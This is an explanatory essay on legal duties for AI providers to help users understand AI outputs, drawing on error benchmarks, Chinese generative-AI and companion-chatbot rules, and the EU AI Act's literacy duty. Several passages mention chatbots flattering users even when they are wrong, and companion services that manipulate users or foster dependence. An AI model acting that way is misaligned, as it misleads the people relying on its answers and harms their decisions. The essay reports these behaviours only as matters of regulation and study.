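# Legal duties on AI providers to make users understand AI outputs

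## What would it mean for a provider to answer for its users' understanding?

Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT produce text, images, sound and video on request. Much of the law on these systems concerns how companies build and test them, but some laws also require providers to help users understand what they are dealing with. A provider is the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. A user is the person who reads the system's outputs and acts on them. The duties range from displaying a line of text under a chat window to guiding people more generally in using the technology. They are all based on the assumption that people who know more about an AI system will make better use of its answers, which depends on what they learn and what they do with that knowledge.

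### Why AI answers are hard to judge

A large language model, the kind of program behind most chatbots, writes by predicting which words should come next. It produces false statements by the same process as true ones, with the same grammar and confident tone. Readers therefore lose the signals that work fairly well for judging whether a person knows a subject, such as hesitation, clumsy wording or vagueness. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a false or invented statement that an AI system presents as fact. Users often struggle to spot hallucinations because they are more likely to ask about things they don't already know.

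How often leading models err depends heavily on the questions. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of difficult factual questions from fields such as law, health, business and software, in which a model may decline to answer. In early November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the most correct answers, at 68%. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it answered about 22 questions in 100 incorrectly and gave a partial answer or declined in the other ten. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. Its published figures work out at about 59 right answers in 100 and only about 5 wrong ones, because it declined far more often.

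The benchmark also yields a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none, when it fails to give the right one. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November. A model that answered 60 of 100 questions correctly would give about 24 wrong answers at that rate, not 59. Artificial Analysis has also removed questions that had become too easy for current models, so all these figures are probably well above the error rate in ordinary use.

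Models do much better on easy questions, but they still make mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 tasks that people solve easily, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated runs and close variants of the same task, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. Misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and a user who can see the image can at least catch those.

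The mistakes in Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* are harder to see because nothing in the wording of the answers reveals them. The British fact-checking charity put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026, and its staff marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, but some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied throughout it.

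None of these numbers measures the share of everyday answers that are false. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for an earlier Astra model, describes a test on real conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. The model made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, but OpenAI cautions that the sample consists of especially error-prone cases and that real use should produce far fewer errors. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC found significant problems in 45% of the AI assistant responses they tested, a figure repeated in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). That study predates the current models.

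### Four things a user might understand

"Understanding AI" can mean at least four things, and a person can have any one of them without the others.

A user may understand that they are talking to an AI system and not a human. This is a single fact that stays the same throughout a conversation, and the provider always knows it. A short message, called an AI notice, is enough to convey it.

A viewer may understand that AI made a particular text, picture or recording. This is a separate matter because someone who sees a synthetic video on a social network may never have dealt with the system that made it. The usual tool is a content label, a visible sign on the content. Many systems also add a machine-readable mark, a hidden signal such as a watermark or metadata that software can detect. Whether AI made something does not determine whether it is accurate, since an AI summary of a court ruling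 may be correct and a genuine photograph can mislead under a false caption.

A user may also know the system's general weaknesses, for example that it invents things or handles recent events poorly. Providers usually address this with an error warning, a disclaimer that AI answers may be wrong. Such general knowledge differs between models, as the gap between Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon shows, and it goes out of date. Researchers at Stanford University followed the known weaknesses of language models over several years. According to Губайловский's Russian news report on the study, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, nearly half of those weaknesses disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them. The newest models hardly ever invent references, but three weaknesses had grown worse, among them sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and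 flatter users even when they are wrong. A user who learned in 2023 to watch for fake citations, and has learned nothing since, would now be watching for a rare error and not for the ones that have grown worse.

Finally, a user may understand whether a particular answer is right. This is what matters most to someone about to act on the answer, but it is also the hardest thing to convey, because it changes with every answer and the provider generally does not know it either when the answer appears.

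### From a notice to a better decision

Suppose a person asks a chatbot how long they have to appeal against a tax bill and gets the wrong date, with a notice below the answer that AI can make mistakes. Such a notice helps only if the provider shows it and the person notices it, perhaps on the two-hundredth time it has appeared. The person must also understand that it covers plain questions about deadlines as well as unusual ones, and believe it although the last fifty answers seemed fine. They then have to act on it, for instance by checking the tax authority's own page, and the action has to improve their decision, which asking a friend who guesses will not do.

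People drop out at each step. If four in five people got through each of the four steps from noticing to acting, only about 41 in 100 would act. Rough survey evidence suggests that real losses can be large. In *AI is becoming an information gateway*, Simon (2026) reported that on average 24% of respondents in nine countries had seen a label in the past week saying that content was made with AI. The figure does not distinguish people who overlooked a label from people who were never shown one. On the step from belief to action, Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, pointed out that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links. Some of the rest may check in other ways, but many answers probably go unchecked.

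Legal duties reach different distances along this path.

| Kind of duty | What the user should understand | How far the duty reaches |
|---|---|---|
| AI notice | The counterpart is AI | Shown; also noticed, where the law requires prominence |
| Content label | AI made or altered the content | Shown; also noticed, where the law requires prominence |
| Machine-readable mark | AI made or altered the content | Not yet shown: software must first detect the mark and display something |
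| Error warning | The system can be wrong | Shown; also noticed, where the law requires prominence |
| Guidance or literacy duty | What the system is good and bad at, and how to use it | Understood, as an aim |
| Consumer protection law | Whatever the company's advertising and design convey | Understood and acted on, by the measure of a hypothetical consumer |
| Civil liability | Whether the particular answer was right | The decision itself, after harm has occurred |

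The guidance duties include China's duty on providers to guide their users and the EU's duty on AI literacy, meaning the knowledge and skills needed to use AI with awareness of its benefits, limits and risks. EU consumer law uses a hypothetical average consumer, who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. A court can therefore decide how that consumer would have understood a message without asking how any real user understood it. Civil liability applies once someone has relied on a false answer and been harmed as a result, and a notice then matters mainly as part of the provider's defence.

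How much a duty demands also depends on its form. Lawyers in France and other civil-law countries distinguish a duty of means from a duty of result. A duty of means requires a person to take reasonable steps. A surgeon, for example, must operate with care but does not promise a cure. Under a duty of result, the person must achieve the stated outcome. A carrier has to deliver the parcel, and a customer whose parcel never arrived need not prove that the carrier was careless.

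By this measure, a rule that a notice must appear on the screen is a modest duty of result. An inspector can check compliance by opening the app. Understanding is much harder to inspect because it varies between users, and the provider controls only some of what shapes it. Lawmakers who want users to understand something therefore tend to write duties of means, which require the provider to inform, guide or take suitable measures. As a result, the rules that are easiest to enforce stop at the early steps, and the rules that aim at later ones are looser.

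A provider would fully answer for users' understanding only if it owed a result at one of those later steps. There is a serious case for this, because the provider has the best data on how its system fails, designs the screen where people read its answers, and can test different designs on large numbers of users. The case against is that the provider would then answer for people who do not read, do not care or were never going to believe it, and might respond by blocking useful functions or shutting out the users who need the most help. A middle course would require the provider to measure what users understand and act on what it finds, without guaranteeing any particular level of understanding.

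### Relying on right answers and rejecting wrong ones

A legal duty to make users understand AI outputs is only worthwhile if that understanding leads to better decisions, and more caution does not always improve decisions. Researchers who study how people use AI call it overreliance when a person accepts a wrong AI answer and underreliance when a person rejects a right one. Appropriate reliance means accepting the right answers and rejecting the wrong ones.

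Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 of them right. A user who rejects an answer has to work out the question alone, and gets it right half the time.

| What the user does | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Rejects 20 answers at random | 16 | 16 | 74 |
| Rejects 15 wrong and 5 right answers | 5 | 5 | 85 |
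| Rejects everything | 0 | 80 | 50 |

Twenty answers picked at random will contain, on average, 16 right ones and 4 wrong ones. The user keeps 64 right answers and makes 10 right decisions of their own, for a total of 74, six fewer than by accepting everything. Overreliance, the number of wrong answers accepted, still falls from 20 to 16, so an experimenter who counted only that would record a success.

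The user who rejects 15 wrong answers and 5 right ones keeps 75 right answers and again adds 10, for a total of 85. Both users were equally distrustful, since they rejected the same number of answers, but they differed in which ones they rejected. With 20 rejections, the number of right decisions is always 70 plus the number of wrong answers rejected, so the user has to reject at least ten wrong answers to do as well as someone who accepts every answer. In general, rejecting an answer helps only when it is less likely to be right than the user's own attempt would be.

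A fixed error warning is the same under all 100 answers, so it doesn't show which 20 are wrong. If it only makes people warier, it pushes them towards the result of 74 right decisions. It can still help if it prompts them to check. If users look things up in a reliable source and get 90% right that way, even rejecting 20 answers at random gives 82 right decisions. Checking takes time, though, and people are less willing to spend it on a film's release date than on the dose of a medicine. The example also assumes that users do equally well on every question. The questions a model gets wrong may be hard for people too, in which case they would gain less from spotting its errors.

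As of December 2026, the relevant laws are China's rules on generative AI services, the EU AI Act, the labelling laws of several jurisdictions, consumer protection law and civil liability law. China's rules deal most directly with what users should understand.

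## What does Chinese law require providers to teach their users?

China's main rules on this subject are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued them as Order No. 15 on 10 July 2023, with the agreement of six other government bodies. They took effect on 15 August and rank below statutes, which affects the penalties. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, but not to systems that a company or university uses only internally.

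Under the Measures, a provider is any organisation or person that offers a service using generative AI, including a firm that builds an app on another company's model. A user is someone who uses the service to generate content. A person who reads a chatbot's answer in a forwarded message is therefore not a user, and the provider has no duty to guide them.

### The three duties in Article 10

Article 10 first requires providers to specify and publish the people, occasions and purposes their service is suitable for. How much users learn from this depends on the service. A provider can easily state that a homework app suits schoolchildren, but a general chatbot has so many purposes that listing them would rule out very little.

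The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* also require providers to guide users towards "a scientific and rational understanding" of generative AI technology, in Digital Policy Alert's unofficial translation, and towards using it lawfully. The Measures do not define "scientific" or "rational", and they prescribe no method, frequency or test. On the wording alone, an interactive tutorial would count as guidance, and a paragraph on a help page might too. The reference to lawful use has little to do with judging answers, since someone can use the technology lawfully and still believe false outputs.

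Finally, providers must take effective measures to keep minors from relying too much on the service or becoming addicted to it. This differs from overreliance in the researchers' sense, because a teenager who asks a chatbot to do all their homework depends on it too much even if every answer is right.

### How the draft changed

The CAC had published a draft of the Measures for comment in April 2023. Cai Peng (2023), of the law firm Zhong Lun, compared the Chinese texts of the draft and the final Measures in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*. Several provisions that relate to users' understanding changed between the two.

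| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Guide users to understand generated content scientifically and use it rationally | Guide users to understand the technology scientifically and rationally and use it lawfully |
| Dependence | Appropriate measures against any user's excessive reliance on generated content, or addiction to it | Effective measures against minors' excessive reliance on the service, or addiction to it |
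| Accuracy | Generated content must be true and accurate | Effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable |
| Information that can affect users' trust and choices | Providers must supply it when the authorities require | No such phrase; providers explain training data and algorithms to inspectors |
| Fine set by the Measures themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

The draft would have required providers to guide users to use "generated content" (生成的内容) rationally. The final text replaces "generated content" with "technology" (技术) and applies "rational" to users' understanding instead of their use. Their use need only be lawful.

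The difference between the draft and the final wording may be small in practice, because anyone who understands how a language model works also knows that its answers can be false, and neither version prescribes a teaching method. Still, a provider can satisfy the final wording with a general lesson about AI, while the draft would have required the lesson to cover the generated content.

The change to the rule on dependence is clearer. The draft covered users of every age and again concerned the content, so it could have applied to an adult who believed whatever a chatbot told them. The final rule covers only minors, though it is somewhat stricter on paper because it requires "effective" rather than "appropriate" measures. Cai considers the duties in the final text more restrained than those in the draft, and infers that the government wanted to encourage the industry.

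### Accuracy and service agreements

Article 4(5) requires providers to take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make the service more transparent and its content more accurate and reliable. This is a duty of means. The draft required content to be true and accurate, which was closer to a duty of result. No provider of a language model could have complied, because a single hallucination would have been a breach.

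The Measures contain both an accuracy duty and a guidance duty, and nothing in them allows a provider to meet one by performing the other. A company that teaches its users to expect errors must still try to reduce them. Better accuracy also helps people who ignore all guidance. If a chatbot improves from 80 to 90 right answers in 100, a user who accepts every answer accepts ten fewer wrong ones.

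Article 9 requires providers to enter into a service agreement with registered users that sets out the rights and duties of both sides. Providers can conveniently include guidance in the agreement and later prove that the user accepted it, but users are unlikely to learn much from it because they typically accept such terms just to get past them. Article 9 also makes the provider responsible as a producer of online content, so a provider cannot escape its duties to regulators by stating that users alone are responsible for what the system generates. Civil claims are separate, and a court in Hangzhou has ruled on one involving a chatbot's false answer.

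### What providers must publish about a system's limits

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, turns parts of the Measures into a checklist. It took effect on 1 November 2025, and Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is an English translation. The "T" in the standard's number means it is recommended, not compulsory. But assessors can use it in the filing and evaluation of services capable of influencing public opinion, so providers of those services have good reason to follow it.

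Under the standard, the provider of a chatbot or similar service must state in a prominent place, such as the homepage, which users, situations and purposes the service is suitable for. It must also tell users about the "limitations of the service", summarise the models and algorithms behind it, and explain what personal information it collects. This second group of facts must appear somewhere easy to view, such as the service agreement. A provider that offers its model to other companies through a programming interface puts all of this information in the technical documentation, which end users are unlikely to see.

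The standard does not specify which limitations a provider must mention or how precisely it must describe them. A statement that answers may be inaccurate seems to be enough, even if the provider knows that its model is weak on particular topics, such as medicine dosages or recent changes in the law. An assessor checks whether the information is displayed, but is not instructed to check whether it is complete, up to date or understandable.

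The standard is more specific about other requirements. Users must be able to reach, within four clicks, the setting that stops a provider from training on their conversations. Assessors must interview the staff who monitor the service to find out whether they understand their duties, and workers who label training data must pass an assessment before they start. The standard does not require any such test for users.

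The standard's rules on accuracy are similarly loose. Providers must use technical measures to reduce errors and bring answers closer to common scientific knowledge and "mainstream perception", and the assessor checks that such measures exist. At least 90% of sampled outputs must also be free of 31 listed risks, most of which concern matters such as political content, discrimination and privacy. The list has a general entry for "false and harmful information", but it includes gross factual errors only for services with higher safety requirements, such as medical or financial information. If an ordinary chatbot gave the wrong deadline for a tax appeal, the error would probably not count against it.

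One rule may even discourage models from saying "I don't know". Models must refuse obviously extreme questions and obvious attempts to obtain illegal content, and must answer all others. The related test allows a model to refuse no more than 5% of a set of acceptable questions on subjects such as Chinese history, culture and gender. This is presumably meant to stop models from avoiding sensitive topics. But the standard does not make clear whether "I don't know" counts as a refusal, and a model that declines when it is unsure gives fewer wrong answers, as Gemini 4 Carbon's results show.

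### Human-like services since July 2026

On 10 April 2026 the CAC and four other bodies issued a second set of rules, the Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction services, which took effect on 15 July. They cover services, such as AI companions, that provide continuing emotional interaction by simulating a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, pointed out that the draft rules might cover only companion chatbots or nearly all chatbots. The final text excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. A general chatbot that many people use as a confidant could therefore still fall under the rules. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the final Measures for not making key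 concepts and the position of the regulated companies clear enough.

The Japanese law firm City-Yuwa (2026) translated the whole of the final text as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*. Article 18 contains three kinds of message:

- Every user must learn, through effective measures, that they are interacting with AI and not with a human being.
- When a provider finds that a user tends towards excessive dependence or addiction, it must remind that user, by a pop-up or in another conspicuous way, that AI generates the content.
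- After every two hours of continuous use, the provider must remind the user, in the conversation or by a pop-up, to watch how long they have been using the service.

In the full text of the rules, the two-hour reminder is a separate sentence and applies to everyone. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists it among the steps for users who show signs of dependence. According to Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026), the reminders about AI are a response to the way long use blurs the boundary between people and machines.

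These messages concern the nature of the service and the time a person spends on it. None of them includes a warning that an answer may be wrong. Two of them are better timed than a fixed line under a chat window because they appear in response to what the user is doing. The provider must observe its users to know when to issue the alert about dependence, but the Measures do not define the signs it should look for.

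Other articles regulate the service's behaviour directly, so they protect even users who understand nothing about AI, which a notice cannot do. Providers may not damage users' real relationships by pleasing users excessively and making them dependent or addicted, which amounts to a limited ban on sycophancy. They also may not emotionally manipulate users into unreasonable decisions that harm the users' interests. If a user shows extreme emotions, the service must respond with calming content and encourage the person to seek help. If there are clear signs of self-harm or a serious financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

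The strictest rules are for minors. Providers may not offer them virtual relatives or partners, and must have a special mode that regularly reminds them of reality and includes options to limit time. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) describes a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI, not with real people.

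Article 15 gives providers a duty toward older people that resembles the 2023 guidance duty but is more substantial. Providers must strengthen their guidance on healthy use, display safety risks conspicuously and respond promptly to questions and requests for help. An older user who doubts a message from a companion app can therefore ask the company about it, which is more useful than reading a general text in advance.

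Article 7 makes the state responsible for teaching the wider public about safety and law, guiding people towards sensible use and promoting AI literacy. The 2023 Measures, by contrast, require providers to guide their users. Those Measures still apply to companion services alongside the new rules.

The operators of two large chatbots, Doubao and Qwen, withdrew the chatbots' "agent" features on 15 July, the day the rules took effect. Many of these agents were characters that users had created. Doubao's operator described the withdrawal as a product adjustment. But in Science and Technology Daily's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026), Sang Jitao of Beijing Jiaotong University connected it with the agents' long-term memory and assigned roles, which can make users feel that they are talking to a real person. If the rules were the reason, the operators found it easier to remove the features than to make them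 compliant.

### Enforcement and penalties

The CAC and its local offices share enforcement with other authorities, such as those for industry and public security. Under the 2023 Measures, they must first apply the penalties in existing laws, including the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. If those laws have no suitable penalty, the authorities can warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. A provider that fails to guide its users therefore faces no fine unless another law imposes one.

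The 2026 Measures follow the same sequence but restore fines. A provider that refuses to correct a breach, or commits a serious one, faces an order to stop the service and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000, according to Latham & Watkins). The fine rises to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan if the breach endangers people's lives or health and causes harm. These fines are small for a company with millions of users, so the order to stop the service is the greater threat.

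In September 2026 the CAC published ten typical enforcement cases, two of which concerned generative AI (CAC, 2026, *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例*). A company in Sichuan offered AI chat and image generation without the visible and hidden marks that China's labelling rules require, and without a proper safety assessment, so the authorities had its mini-program taken offline. A company in Jiangsu ran two websites that gave access to several large models without a safety assessment. The authorities warned it under the 2023 Measures and other rules and ordered it to correct the problem.

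None of the ten cases concerns a failure to guide users, but the list is only a selection, so regulators may have acted on the duty in other cases. A case about poor guidance would be harder to bring than one about a missing label or assessment report, because officials would first have to decide what good guidance is.

### Is "guide" an enforceable standard?

Neither Chinese nor foreign scholars seem to have examined closely whether the duty to "guide" users in Article 10 is enforceable. The duty is legally binding, because the penalties apply to any breach of the Measures. A regulator could therefore act against a provider that offered no guidance. Acting against a provider that had published a short and useless help page would be much harder, since the Measures don't set minimum content for the guidance or a way to judge whether it has worked.

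Some scholarship on neighbouring duties supports a demanding reading. In *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展*, Chen Zihan (2026), of the Beijing Institute of Technology, argues that a user's formal consent loses its legitimacy when manipulation has produced it. Chen would place responsibility on the provider because it is best able to recognise and prevent the risks. By that reasoning, a company should not be able to defend a misleading design by pointing to a message the user dismissed. Yet Chen also warns against well-meant rules that go too far, and approves of how the 2026 Measures treat adults, mainly through reminders, choices and an easy exit. Forcing adults to complete a lesson before using a chatbot would fit badly with this view.

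Others think the rules lack detail. Xin Yanyan of Fudan University, in Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), says the principles behind the 2026 rules still need to be turned into product designs that companies can implement and auditors can check. Dong and Wang want regulation to move from formal compliance towards rules that suit the actual risks, partly by assessing risks in advance. Fan Kefeng, whose institute is listed first among the 2025 standard's drafters, calls for supporting standards in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). All three proposals concern human-like services, but Article 10 lacks at least as much detail.

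More detailed requirements would not necessarily be better enforced. In its note on the 2025 standard, CSET questions how enforceable the stricter requirements are, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. A requirement to teach users about a model's weaknesses would be hard to enforce for the same reason, since the provider would have to revise the lesson with each new version.

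Liu Chengwei and Ma Ruicong (2025), in *生成式人工智能使用者注意义务的规范来源*, argue that people who use generative AI usually have a duty of their own to check its results, and that professional users in high-risk settings have a considerably stricter one. This could make the provider's duty more concrete, because guiding users would then include telling them that they must check and showing them how. It could also weaken the provider's duty in practice, if providers answered every complaint by saying that the user should have checked.

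The authorities could settle much of this without a new law. Under Article 16 of the 2023 Measures, they must develop graded rules or guidelines for particular uses of generative AI. They could, for example, list the weaknesses that a medical chatbot must explain, or require its provider to test the explanation on a sample of users.

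## Whom does the EU's AI literacy duty cover, and what does it now demand?

Chinese law requires providers to guide users of their services, whereas the EU's AI literacy duty concerns an organisation's own staff. The EU duty is in Article 4 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Article 4 began to apply on 2 February 2025, and lawmakers rewrote it in July 2026.

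The duty binds both providers and deployers. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority in a professional capacity, such as a hospital or law firm that uses a chatbot. Cabral (2025), writing on the blog EU Law Analysis, points out that Article 4 sits among the Act's general provisions, apart from its classification of systems by risk. Read on its own, the article applies to every AI system that meets the Act's definition. The duty therefore covers many systems, though its wording shows that it covers rather few people.

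### The old and the new wording

Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025) contains the original text. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", contains the new text and also amends many other parts of the Act.

| | From 2 February 2025 | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Providers and deployers | Providers and deployers, with support from the European Commission and member states |
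| What they must do | Take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" | Take "measures to support the development of AI literacy" |
| Whose literacy counts | Staff, and others who operate and use AI systems on the organisation's behalf | The same people |
| What they must take into account | Those people's knowledge, experience and training, the context of use, and the people on whom the system will be used | The same factors |
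| Guaranteed level | Not mentioned | No duty to guarantee any individual's level |

The old text set a target for AI literacy, the "sufficient level", and the new text sets none. But the words "to their best extent" already limited the old duty to what an organisation could reasonably do. Clemens, who runs a platform for freelancers, therefore overstates the change in *EU AI Act Article 4* (2026) by repeating the view that a duty of result became a duty of means.

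Suppose a hospital gives its nurses a one-hour course on chatbots, and many of them still accept any answer a chatbot gives about doses. Under the old wording, an authority could have argued that the nurses' literacy was insufficient and that the hospital could have done more. Now the authority would have to show that the course was unsuitable for those nurses and that task, because their poor understanding is not in itself a breach. The hospital can dispute such a claim with the course materials and the attendance list.

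### Why a chatbot's customers fall outside the duty

Suppose a bank puts a chatbot on its website. As the deployer, it must support the AI literacy of the employees who run the chatbot, and of any outside agency that runs it for the bank. The bank has no such duty under Article 4 to a customer who asks the chatbot about mortgage rates, because the customer is not on its staff and does not use the system on its behalf. The company that developed the chatbot has the same duty to its own engineers and support workers, but not to the people who chat with its product.

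The customer is not a deployer either, because the Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional activity (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke). A freelance translator who uses the same chatbot for paid work is a deployer. Clemens concludes that freelancers must therefore look after their own AI literacy, but the Act's literacy article mentions only staff and others acting on the deployer's behalf, and someone who works alone may have neither.

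The Commission reads the duty in much the same way. At a webinar described in Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Provides Guidance on AI Literacy Requirement* (2025), its representative said that even companies with simple customer-service chatbots should train their own staff. The Commission wrote in its questions and answers on the duty, *AI Literacy*, that Article 4 protects affected persons only "indirectly". It did list "a client" among the outsiders who might operate AI on an organisation's behalf. This presumably means a business client working with the organisation's system, since an ordinary customer does not act on anyone else's behalf. The Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator that enforces the duty, mentions contractors and service providers but not clients.

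An organisation does have to consider the people on whom it will use the system when it decides what its staff should know. For example, a bank with many elderly customers might teach its employees to notice when a customer has misunderstood the chatbot.

The Act's definition of AI literacy covers more people than the duty in Article 4. Article 3(56) defines it as the skills, knowledge and understanding that allow providers, deployers and "affected persons" to deploy AI in an informed way and to become aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. The reference to deployment fits affected persons badly, because someone whose loan application is assessed by an AI system does not deploy it. Recital 20, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, mentions suitable ways to interpret an AI system's output and, for affected persons, the knowledge they need to understand how AI-assisted decisions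 will affect them. A recital can help a court interpret an article, but it does not create a duty, and the wording of Article 4 leaves little room to add customers.

### Wider proposals during the drafting

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no article on AI literacy. The idea came up in the European Parliament, where some early versions concerned the whole population. An amendment tabled in the Culture Committee in April 2022, preserved on the website Parltrack, defined AI literacy as something for "both citizens and operators". An opinion from the Legal Affairs Committee (European Parliament, 2022) proposed a definition that included affected persons and linked literacy to democratic control of AI. The committee also wanted a policy of education, training and awareness to accompany the Act and help address the digital divide.

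Parliament's position of June 2023, summarised in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, would have had the EU and its member states promote AI literacy across sectors, including among affected persons, through education and retraining. The final Act kept affected persons in its definition of AI literacy, but the binding article covered only an organisation's own people.

Even Parliament's wider version made governments responsible for teaching the public. Unlike China's Measures, it did not ask the company behind a chatbot to teach its customers. This division has survived. Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* describes public awareness as a task for EU institutions and staff competence as one for organisations. One good reason for the division is that schools and public broadcasters can teach people who would never open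 a company's help page. But the provider often knows how its chatbot is currently failing, which a school cannot know.

### How the duty survived in a weaker form

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to relieve companies of the duty. Under the text quoted in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), the Commission and member states would merely "encourage" providers and deployers to train their people. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) called the existing obligation "unspecified" and noted that deployers of high-risk systems would still have training duties. *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)*, an analysis by the law firm Cuatrecasas, adds that the Commission wanted to avoid overlap with those duties.

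The Council, which represents the member states' governments, also favoured a voluntary model. It adopted its negotiating position on 13 March 2026, and two parliamentary committees adopted a joint report five days later, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Parliament opposed removing the binding duty. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that Parliament wanted to keep it in proportion to what each organisation does. The final text is a compromise that keeps the duty binding but requires less than before.

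Lawmakers reasoned in recital 8 of the amending regulation that strict obligations would not suit every kind of provider and deployer, and that data showed an additional burden, "particularly for smaller enterprises". They said AI literacy should be a strategic priority whether or not the law requires it.

The concern about small firms is reasonable. A bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements has no training department, and Clemens recalls that a training industry grew up around the undefined "sufficient level". But the old duty already varied with the context of use, and the Commission had told companies that they needed neither a certificate nor a standard course, so much of the burden may have come from uncertainty about what was enough. The new wording removes the fear of falling short of an unknown level, but it doesn't define how much "support" is enough either. The amendment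 also relaxed the duty for everyone, including the largest AI companies, which can easily afford a staff course.

There is also little evidence behind the change. The Commission did not prepare an impact assessment because it considered its amendments technical and saw no policy options worth comparing. But removing a duty from every provider and deployer in the EU was more than a technical change, and a lighter duty was an obvious alternative, since Parliament proposed one and the final law contains one. The Commission's estimated savings of roughly €297 million to €433 million were for the entire package, including many changes unrelated to literacy.

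Some critics objected to the amendment's general direction. *AI literacy is not a luxury*, from the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, calls for literacy across society, with both the public and private sectors involved. *AI literacy workplace framework*, from the German think tank interface, argues that general definitions are insufficient. It proposes that the depth of workers' knowledge should depend on how much they work with AI and how serious the consequences are, and it calls for a way to measure that knowledge. The amendment instead gives organisations less reason to measure their staff's knowledge, because they need not guarantee any level of it.

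AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), by contrast, welcomed the result as pragmatic. AI Campus is a German learning platform that offers free courses for meeting the duty, so it had an interest in the duty's survival.

### What organisations have to do

The Commission's questions and answers, published in 2025 before the amendment, describe a minimum programme. An organisation should give its people a general understanding of AI and of the systems it uses, consider whether it is a provider or a deployer, and work out what its employees need to know about the risks. It should then design its measures accordingly, allowing for differences in what people already know.

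In one example, the Commission says that employees who use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate texts should learn about the specific risks, "for example hallucination". An error warning conveys the same general knowledge. An employer can also show staff which of their tasks produce the most errors and how to check an answer, but the guidance does not go into such detail.

The Commission was more demanding about teaching methods. It warned that giving staff a system's instructions, or asking them to read them, may often be "ineffective and insufficient". If professionals need more than a manual, a line of text under a chat window seems unlikely to be enough for the public. Yet the Commission also stated that organisations need not measure what their employees know, so an employer can comply without finding out whether the training worked.

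The Bundesnetzagentur has updated its guidance for the new wording, and the minimum it sets out is almost the same as the Commission's was in 2025. An organisation should ensure a general understanding of AI, consider its own role and the risks of the particular system, and keep up with new developments. It does not need standardised training, outside certificates or an AI officer. The regulator recommends recording the content, length and participants of each measure, and regularly checking whether the measures met their objectives. The amendment has changed little in practice for a company that followed the earlier advice, and mainly makes it harder for an authority to object to the results.

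There is little evidence of what organisations have done. The European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy* describes a public collection of more than 40 literacy programmes from companies and public bodies. The Commission gathered them in two surveys, one among companies that had made voluntary pledges under its AI Pact and one open to any organisation. Respondents chose to reply and were probably prouder of their programmes than most. The Commission checks entries for transparency and reliability but does not evaluate the programmes, so the collection offers ideas for training but does not show how common training is or whether it improves anyone's judgement.

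### Enforcement and penalties

National market surveillance authorities have been able to enforce Article 4 since 2 August 2026. Germany's authority is the Bundesnetzagentur, under an implementing law that Clemens dates to 29 July. *The EU just started enforcing AI Act Article 4* (2026), an article by the software vendor MuchSkills, names the new AI Office of Ireland as another enforcer.

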